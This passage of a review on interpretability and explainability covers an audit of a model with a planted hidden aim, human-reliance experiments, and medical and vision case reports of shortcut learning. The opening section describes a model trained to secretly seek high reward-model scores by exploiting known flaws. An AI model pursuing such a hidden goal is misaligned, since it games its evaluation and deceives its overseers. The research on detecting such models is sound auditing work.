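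Three teams could examine the model's weights and training data as well as talk to it. All three discovered the aim, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to make the model reveal its behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not discover the aim.

This is one of the more encouraging results for internal methods, because the teams didn't know what kind of fault to expect. But it doesn't isolate what those methods contributed. The three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited. A team might have found the model's aim by reading those documents, without looking inside the network. To measure what internal tools add, researchers would have to give some teams the data and the model's answers, give others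 the weights too, and repeat this on many models. With four teams and one model, differences in skill or luck could also have affected the result.

Every team examined a model with a hidden aim, so the exercise could not measure false alarms, unlike the classifier experiments that included sound networks.

Once a team suspected that the model was trying to get high scores from its reward model, the team could also predict oddities it hadn't seen yet and check for them by asking suitable questions. A heatmap usually doesn't make such predictions possible.

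### When interpretation counts as evaluation

Lee and colleagues want researchers to treat such predictions as the standard. They argue that interpreting a model can be a way to evaluate it, not just to illustrate its behaviour, if the resulting claims meet three conditions. A claim must be falsifiable, so that some test could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, by which they mean that it holds across repeated runs and for inputs unlike those used to find it. And it must be predictive, so that testers can use it to predict where the model will fail.

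They illustrate the difference with translation. The English phrase "the doctor" doesn't reveal the doctor's sex, but Spanish requires a choice between "el doctor" and "la doctora". In their example, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron (a single unit in the network) that produces the masculine form. The neuron could be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be correct. Both interpretations fit all the training data, but researchers could distinguish them by testing a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, for which they predict different translations.

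As with the hospital's marker, the interpretation suggests a test, but only the output can show whether the translation is wrong. Under Lee and colleagues' third condition, the evidence for an interpretation comes from behavioural tests, which is closer to ordinary evaluation than their title suggests.

They rate four families of methods against the conditions:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
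|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck model first identifies concepts chosen by experts, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray, and bases its diagnosis on them. If the model gets a concept wrong, an expert can correct it and see whether the diagnosis improves. Lee and colleagues cite a study of knee X-rays in which such corrections clearly improved performance. By contrast, they see a map of a transformer's attention more as an aid to intuition than as a testable claim.

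The ratings are broad judgements about whole families, and the paper sets no threshold for a "yes". Rating individual claims would be more informative. An attention map can be the basis of a falsifiable claim if someone commits to one, for example that changing the most heavily weighted word will change the answer. The compact proofs for toy networks easily meet the first two conditions within their limited set of inputs.

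Written reasons have a mixed record against these conditions. The claim that a trace acknowledges whatever changed the answer is falsifiable, and the hint experiments refuted it for every model tested, though some models acknowledged the hints far more often than others. The rates are also hard to reproduce, with both 39% and 74.8% reported for DeepSeek-R1. Mayne and colleagues' measure is close to the third condition, which explanations partly meet for cases that differ in one or two features.

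Among internal methods, the 2025 comparisons rank probes above sparse autoencoders, as the table does. But the table rates both "maybe" for predictiveness, which is generous if that means predicting failures. A detector that recognises new kinds of harmful request generalises well, but it doesn't forecast where the model will make mistakes. The auditing exercise came closer, because knowing the model's hidden aim did allow such forecasts, but the researchers had planted that aim themselves. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers could predict failures from the geometry of the activations, for example if the directions for "doctor" and "male" lie unusually close together. They admit that several geometric quantities could be used and that each gives a different prediction. Their suggestion remains a hypothesis until someone chooses one quantity and compares its forecasts with a model's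 errors on new data.

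## Experiments with people who use explanations

A faithful explanation helps a radiologist only if she makes better decisions with it, and researchers can find that out only by testing it with people, which few do. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in the evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers) reported a study with people. Nauta and colleagues found 22%, but they reviewed papers from leading conferences that introduced an explanation method. Suh and colleagues searched a far wider literature by keyword, so they may have missed studies that described their participants in other words.

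Studies with people measure different outcomes. Some ask participants whether they like an explanation or trust the system. The outcome that matters for reliability is appropriate reliance, which means that people follow the system when it is right and override it when it is wrong.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

The simplest measure counts how often people end up agreeing with correct advice and disagreeing with incorrect advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that someone who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same answer without it. They therefore ask for an answer before the advice and another one after it. They leave out the cases in which the first answer already matched the advice, and compute two shares from the rest:

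relative AI reliance = (wrong first answers corrected after correct advice) / (all wrong first answers followed by correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (correct first answers kept despite incorrect advice) / (all correct first answers followed by incorrect advice)

Suppose a radiologist reads 100 films alone and gets 80 right. The network then gives correct advice on 15 of her 20 mistakes and incorrect advice on 10 of the films she read correctly. She corrects 9 of the 15 mistakes and keeps her answer on 8 of the 10 films where the advice is wrong, so her relative AI reliance is 60% and her relative self-reliance is 80%. She finishes with 87 correct answers (80 + 9 − 2), compared with 80 on her own and 85 for the network alone.

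Now suppose that heatmaps make the network more convincing, whether it is right or wrong. She corrects 12 of the 15 mistakes but keeps her answer on only 6 of the 10 other films. Her total rises to 88 (80 + 12 − 4), so the heatmaps look slightly helpful if only accuracy is measured, although she now accepts twice as many wrong suggestions. On the two-part measure, her AI reliance rises by 20 percentage points and her self-reliance falls by the same amount.

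Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on 200 people who had to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person judged 16 reviews, chosen so that the program's advice was right half the time. One group saw only the advice, while the other also saw LIME's highlights of the words that had most influenced the program. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, and relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them.

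The second difference could easily be chance, and Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the highlights didn't just make people follow more advice whether or not it was correct. But the experiment was too small to rule that out. Based on their test statistic, self-reliance could have fallen by as much as 10 points, about the same as the rise in AI reliance. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly either, at 53.9% without highlights and 56.3% with them.

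### Trust ratings and warranted trust

Many experiments ask people how much they trust a system, but trust is an attitude and can differ from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that his advice is the best option. In the hotel review experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without highlights and 4.40 with them, even though one kind of reliance had changed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who used the underlying evidence more tended to report less reliance on the system, while people who used its explanations more tended to report more.

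Misleading explanations can also increase trust. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which all participants judged the same biased model. Participants were almost ten times more likely to trust the model when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

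Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define trust relative to a contract, which is a specific behaviour that the user expects from the system, such as diagnosing pneumonia correctly at a new hospital. Trust is warranted if the system's ability to keep the contract causes the trust. If a radiologist would trust the network just as much after someone replaced it with one that reads the marker, her trust is unwarranted, even if the original network is good. Researchers can't tell from a single rating whether trust is warranted, so they have to vary the quality of the system and see whether trust changes with it.

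### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

Rudin's case for inherently interpretable models would be stronger if people who can follow a model's computation were better at noticing when it goes wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model.

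The model was a simple formula that added amounts for features such as floor area and the number of bathrooms. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 participants to five groups. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight features, and saw either the formula or only its predictions. For ordinary apartments, the predictions were the same in all four groups, so any difference between these groups had to come from how the researchers presented the model. Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate.

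People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at guessing its predictions. They didn't follow those predictions any more closely than people with the hidden eight-feature formula, although doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. The experiment also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so its price for this apartment was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected the price less than people who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

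One invented apartment is limited evidence for a general claim about mistakes. People who saw the formula made worse estimates of the selling price of a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which gives the claim some support, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance. They think the formula gave people too much to look at, so people overlooked the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't almost disappeared.

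### Guessing the model's answer

Many studies ask people to predict a model's output, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did in the first step of their experiment. This is a proxy task, an artificial exercise used in place of a real decision. Mayne and colleagues used a version of this task to test language models' explanations, with models instead of people making the predictions. Buçinca and colleagues examined whether results from a proxy task also hold for real decisions.

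Participants saw 24 photographs of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI that was wrong about a quarter of the meals. In the proxy task, 183 participants guessed whether the AI would classify a meal as containing more than a certain percentage of fat. In the real task, other participants received the AI's recommendation and decided for themselves whether the meal exceeded that percentage. Each person saw two kinds of explanation, one that listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and one that showed four meals it had identified as similar.

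In the proxy task, people trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar meals. In the real task, they trusted and preferred explanations that listed ingredients, but they recognised the AI's errors better when they saw similar meals. A developer who relied on the ratings from the real task would have chosen the less useful explanation. The proxy ratings happened to favour the more useful one, but they would have misled the developer about what users prefer in the real task.

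Buçinca and colleagues think proxy tasks mislead because they force people to study the explanation. When people have their own decision to make, they can skip that effort. This may also be why the people who could best predict the apartment formula's output were no better at catching its mistake.

### Agreement and the accuracy of the model

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, list eight studies that had made explanations look useful because people did better with them than alone. In all eight, the model alone did better than people with explanations. In one, people correctly classified 51.1% of hotel reviews as fake or genuine on their own, the model 87.0%, and the two together 74.6%. People could reach the same 74.6% without ever noticing the model's mistakes, by copying its answer in about 65% of cases and using their own in the rest.

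The model's accuracy can therefore decide whether explanations seem to help. Suppose people are right about 75% of films on their own and can't tell when the model is wrong. They use its answer in some share of cases and their own in the others, so

team accuracy = (share followed × model accuracy) + (share not followed × people's own accuracy)

Suppose also that explanations are persuasive and raise the share followed from 50% to 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong.

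| Model accuracy | Team accuracy without explanations | Team accuracy with explanations | Wrong suggestions accepted per 100 films |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 5 without, 7 with |
| 60% | 67.5% | 64.5% | 20 without, 28 with |

People react to the explanations in the same way in both rows. Yet explanations would improve accuracy by three percentage points in an experiment with the 90% model and reduce it by three points in an experiment with the 60% model. The size of the change is the increase in the share followed (0.2) multiplied by the gap between the model's accuracy and people's own (0.15), so it doesn't show whether people can recognise errors.

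Bansal and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing examples on which the model was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions right. To earn the largest bonuses for the reviews, participants had to beat the model. The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, but no explanation.

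On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the model's answer and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the model alone. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy in any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explaining the answer made people about 5% more accurate when the model was wrong, perhaps because most of its mistakes there were easy to spot.

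Better explanations may not solve the problem. Bansal and colleagues also tested explanations that one of them had prepared, and these didn't significantly improve accuracy either. For the reviews, the researcher chose a short, convincing phrase for each possible answer, and the program highlighted it. For the logic questions, the researcher wrote short arguments. Participants still liked these explanations. For beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw the hand-picked phrases called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

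Later studies face the same confound. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will make them more accurate, even if it gives them no information about whether the advice is correct.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), plain-language explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points when the system gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of input. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. The effect of explanations on whether people followed advice didn't differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice so, as the paper cautions,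 the results don't show that explanations helped people tell the two apart.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used Schemmer and colleagues' two measures and found a clearer trade-off. Explanations that included examples made people more likely to adopt correct advice than explanations that only scored features. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own answer when it was correct than people who saw no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, and the interval for this loss of self-reliance runs from 1.0% to 24.6%.

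### Clinicians and a biased model

The experiment closest to the X-ray example appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in case descriptions based on real patients. An AI model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 didn't. The explanations were heatmaps of the chest X-ray. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the results.

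Without AI, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heatmaps. The researchers also trained biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Such a model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. On these figures, a model without heatmaps would lower the clinicians' overall accuracy if more than about a fifth of its advice were biased in this way.

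The heatmaps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density common in patients over 80, but they didn't help clinicians regain the accuracy they had lost. According to the argument from explanation to reliability, clinicians should have noticed the irrelevant features and discounted the model's advice. Jabbour's explanation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap means before they can act on it. In this case they had to realise that the highlighted area showed bone density, that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and that age was a bad basis for the diagnosis.

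The participants were clinicians, the fault was serious, and the heatmaps did point to it, so this is strong evidence against relying on heatmaps to protect patients from a model that uses a shortcut. It also weakens the argument that explanations will make teams of clinicians and AI systems better, at least when the explanations are heatmaps, which are only one kind. The participants judged written cases, which aren't the same as real patients.

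Other medical studies provide little evidence to the contrary. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans and were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with a saliency map as well. The gain from adding the saliency map wasn't statistically significant. In another, with 118 people, counterfactual explanations did better than LIME on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and high ratings for trust and satisfaction don't show that people would catch a model's errors.

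### Combining the experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison. The results depended far more on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination outperformed both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

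Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same set-up for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time in both of the following cases:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations will be least useful to the people who need them most, because someone who can't recognise a fake review will also struggle to judge the reasons for calling it fake. The experiments varied greatly, and there were too few to test whether explanations work better with some types of AI than with others, so the pooled result doesn't show that every kind of explanation is useless.

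That analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). This time, however, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002).

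This is the most favourable large-scale result for explanations, but it doesn't show that they improve appropriate reliance, because the gain over people alone also grows when people follow a better AI more often, as in the row for the 90% model above. Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. They didn't correct for the number of comparisons, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers. A second AI system agreed with 90% of the decisions it checked at the first screening and 83% at the full review, and it found no wrong figures in a sample of 30 papers. The human checks were small.

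A language model's explanation of a diagnosis may also help doctors even if it reveals little about how the model works, because it is usually about the patient, whereas a heatmap describes the model. A doctor can learn from the explanation that a certain drug causes the symptoms she sees, look this up and correct her diagnosis, even if the text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that earlier studies of doctors assisted by language models focused on whether the models' diagnoses were correct and neglected the effect of the explanations.

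### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) tries to explain these mixed results. In some studies, explanations let people and AI together outperform either alone, but in most they do not, and explanations that score the importance of features rarely have this effect. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps when it lets people verify the answer. Checking the explanation is worthwhile only if it takes less effort than doing the task from scratch. For example, if a program draws a route through a large maze, following the line with a finger is much quicker than solving the maze, and a line that crosses a wall is obviously wrong.

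In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to test whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people rely on it. Explanations made people less likely to accept a wrong answer when the maze was hard to solve, but not when it was easy. This is good evidence that effort matters, because the researchers varied the difficulty themselves. Mazes are an ideal case, though, because people can confirm that a route is correct by following it.

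The account also fits Bansal and colleagues' results. People needed about 17 seconds to judge a review. A highlighted sentence of praise doesn't show that the whole review is positive, because the review may end with a complaint. Checking requires reading the rest, which is the original task. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every option, right or wrong. Judging whether an argument was sound took much the same reasoning as answering the question.

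A heatmap over the lungs has the same weakness. It shows the radiologist where to look, but she still has to read the film to know whether the patient has pneumonia. If a language model says that a patient had a fever last week, she can check the claim by opening the patient's record. Explanations that cite evidence have this advantage, provided that people look at the evidence.

People often accept an AI's advice without thinking it through, so some researchers make them think first, a technique called cognitive forcing. Buçinca and colleagues cite a study by Green and Chen that compared several ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. People did best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar in their third experiment, where 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before learning that there was a model. Those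 who then saw the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments. Because this compares separate experiments rather than randomly assigned groups, other differences might explain part of the improvement.

Deciding first doesn't by itself stop people from accepting wrong advice. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel review experiment, everyone answered before seeing the advice, but they still abandoned about 30% of their correct answers when the program contradicted them. Deciding first also does little when the person and the system make the same mistake. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion. A radiologist who has already decided on pneumonia is therefore unlikely to question a heatmap that highlights the marker if the network's diagnosis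 matches hers.

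## Case reports: how failures of real systems were found

In an experiment with a planted fault, the researchers know from the start what is wrong, but when a real system fails, somebody has to discover it. Published case reports describe what gave the first warning and what people did next to find the cause.

### A model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. On one data set, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, meaning it had an 86% chance of ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features, had an AUC of 0.77.

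The project also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate than the network, but one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the researchers took the rule to the project's doctors, who regarded asthma as a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the pattern to choose whom to send home could have denied these patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

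The researchers decided against using the network. They could have corrected what it had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they didn't know what else it had learned. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, the network might have rated pregnancy as protective. They chose logistic regression instead, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight for asthma by hand.

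The rule that caused concern came from a different model. Caruana and colleagues assume that the network had learned the pattern too, because a cruder program had found it in similar records. This is plausible, but they report no test of it, such as changing the asthma entry in a few patients' records from "no" to "yes" and checking whether the network's predicted risk fell. The case therefore shows that a readable model can reveal a problem in the data, but nobody explained the network itself.

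There were also similar problems that the rules didn't reveal. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 patients from the old project. The model adds up one curve per feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is less readable. The curves showed the asthma pattern again, along with a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original researchers hadn't noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not yet confirmed it.

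London disputes the usual lesson of this case. He argues that the model was right about who would die under existing care, and that hospitals could even use it to find patients who need more than the standard treatment. He thinks the mistake was to expect records of deaths under existing care to show who would be safe without it. The same problem extends beyond asthma, because every patient's outcome depends partly on treatment that the data didn't record. With fuller records, London argues, even a simple system would learn that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He wants developers to work out which decisions a data set can support and validate the model for those decisions.

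Caruana accepts much of this. He points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the asthma pattern in its model, while a hospital deciding whom to admit would not. The remaining disagreement is about how anyone would have noticed the mismatch. Testing the model on held-out patients couldn't reveal it, because they had received the same kind of care. A test at another hospital would probably have missed it too if doctors there also treated asthma aggressively. A clinical trial might have revealed it, but perhaps only after doctors using the model had sent some asthmatic patients home.

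London is right about what was wrong, and the developers could in principle have seen it by asking what their outcome data measured. But by Caruana's account, they took the question to the doctors only after they saw the rule. The doctors' knowledge was essential because the rule fit the records but was wrong about the danger of asthma. Oh and Jin make the general argument that a correct description of a model doesn't show how the world works.

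### The photographer's tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type that summarises small local patterns in the image. They scored both by average precision, which is highest when every picture of an object ranks above every picture without it. Across all 20 kinds of object, the network scored 72% and the older classifier 60%. On horses, the two were almost level, at 81.6% and 80.5%.

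For one horse picture, the network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a similar tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the older classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network was barely affected. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older classifier classified the picture as a horse.

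Nobody had noticed the tag in almost a decade, and Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it would probably still be unknown without heatmaps. That is hard to establish, since someone browsing the horse pictures might have spotted it. The scores were only a weak clue. The older classifier did surprisingly well on horses compared with the network, but it also matched the network on chairs and sofas.

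The tag can't account for the whole score on horses, because most of the horse pictures didn't have one. In many of the untagged pictures, the classifier relied on hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. Lapuschkin and colleagues identified these strategies with SpRAy, their program for grouping similar heatmaps. SpRAy also revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They had padded the photographs to make them square, and the network had learned to recognise aeroplanes partly from the plain blue padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

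The name "Clever Hans" comes from a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the faces of the people who questioned him, and he couldn't answer when he couldn't see them. Removing a cue can therefore expose a shortcut in a horse or a classifier without an explanation of its inner workings, but someone has to think of the right cue first.

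### Pneumonia at a third hospital

The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from the two hospital systems that supplied its training data, but only 0.815 at a third system, in Indiana. In the first two systems, 34.2% of films from Mount Sinai in New York were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Because of this difference, a rule that ranked films only by hospital would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test.

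The developers could have found a clue without testing on films from Indiana. Identifying a film's hospital improves the AUC only when the test set mixes films from both hospitals. When Zech and colleagues scored each hospital's films separately, the same network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, far below the pooled 0.931.

They then tested the suspected cause directly by assembling sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the total number of pneumonia cases the same and varied only how those cases were divided between the hospitals.

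| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC on pooled films | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more accurately the diagnosis could be predicted from the hospital alone, the better the network scored on the pooled films, but this advantage disappeared on the Indiana films. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia, but the gap between the two columns is large in both unequal cases.

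Heatmaps played a smaller part in this investigation, since the ones that highlighted the metal token came from the separate network that identified hospitals. The researchers found another difference only by looking through the films themselves. Mount Sinai's emergency department used a different make of scanner from its wards, and the hospital stored those images with inverted colours and distinctive text. A network could tell the two departments apart perfectly, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a system built for one hospital could have used the scanner as a shortcut.

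The pooled network's 0.815 in Indiana was higher than the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained at a single hospital, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The result therefore doesn't show that pooling the hospitals made the network worse, though it is sometimes read that way. The external test did clearly show that the 0.931 was inflated, and a hospital that bought the network because of that score would have been disappointed even if no better network existed.

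### COVID-19 detectors

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee used external tests and explanations together. They copied the way several teams had built their COVID-19 detectors. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 other X-rays came from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sets of X-rays therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

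The detectors lost half their performance on films from elsewhere, which was the first sign of trouble. The researchers checked other possible causes before blaming shortcuts. Simpler models lost as much performance, and so did the original ones when the researchers counted only films on which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Training on films from a single Spanish region, which the researchers had expected to contain fewer misleading differences, didn't solve the problem either.

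Saliency maps then suggested what the detectors were using. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on the films, or the edges of the image. The researchers also trained a generative network to make ordinary films look like COVID-19 films and vice versa. The network changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed the letters.

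Finally, they edited films. Swapping the letters between a COVID-19 film and an ordinary one changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the film raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the detectors also used the patient's position.

Both collections of films had the same difference in position, so a detector could have used it to do well on the external test. Some of the remaining performance may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that an external test isn't enough and that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for using such systems in hospitals. They make a good case for investigating beyond the external score, but a weaker one for requiring explanations, because the maps only showed possible shortcuts and the researchers needed the edited films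 to show that these mattered. Their claim that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease is an inference, since they didn't measure how much of the remaining half depended on shortcuts.

Testers can also look for shortcuts in the data before anyone builds a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses classifiers that each look for one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate COVID-19 films from the others better than chance, the data contain that shortcut, but the method can't rule out shortcuts based on properties that no one tested. The sharpness and contrast shortcuts were both present in COVIDx, an early public collection made by computer scientists, and absent from three collections that medical professionals had curated.

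A year after COVID-19 appeared, a systematic review found a lack of clinically usable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* names shortcuts as a major reason for this.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it. Several external validations, including one published by Wong and colleagues in 2021, found that it ranked patients poorly by risk and that its risk estimates didn't match how often patients actually developed sepsis.

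Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, have since run the original model silently alongside its replacement at four health systems. The original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. When the alarm threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 7% to 14% of flagged patients had sepsis, which means about 6 to 13 false alarms for every correct one.

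Nobody needed an explanation of the model to discover this. Wong and colleagues based their suspicions about the cause on the model's design. It used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model can score well by reflecting the doctor's suspicion without giving her new information. Wong and colleagues also mention that the comparison used outcome labels that weren't clinical.

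Epic's original model was a logistic regression, one of the more readable types. Its replacement combines many decision trees, which are much harder to follow, and it performed better at all four health systems. The improvement can't be attributed to the type of model alone, because Epic also corrected design problems and adjusted the new version to each site's data. But using a readable type of model didn't prevent hundreds of hospitals from installing the original, which performed poorly.

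Even an external test can overstate a model's performance, depending on which scores are counted. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 31,951 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.86 when they counted only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, and 0.62 when they counted every score. Staff have to respond to scores as they arrive, without knowing which will be the highest, so the lower figure is probably closer to their experience.

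The discovery didn't end the original model's use. Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still running it in August 2025.

### First alarms and later diagnoses

| What gave the first alarm | Case | What was wrong | How people investigated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A readable model | Pneumonia risk | Rated asthma as protective | Doctors explained the pattern by the care these patients received |
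| A heatmap | Horse pictures | Used a copyright tag | Researchers removed and added the tag |
| Heatmaps grouped by a program | Aeroplane pictures | Used the padding at the edges | Researchers changed the padding |
| An external test | Pneumonia on X-rays | Used differences between hospitals | A controlled experiment, with heatmaps to illustrate the cue |
| An external test | COVID-19 on X-rays | Used letters and patient position | Saliency maps, a generative network and edited films |
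| External tests | Epic sepsis model | Ranked patients poorly and gave many false alarms | Researchers examined its inputs and outcome labels |

Explanations gave the first sign of a fault in three of the six cases. In all three, the fault was easy to name once somebody saw it, and people confirmed or interpreted it by other means. The external tests could expose a failure even when nobody could name its cause. But a developer can't tell from a lower score in Indiana what to repair, so researchers often turned to explanations after the first sign of a problem.

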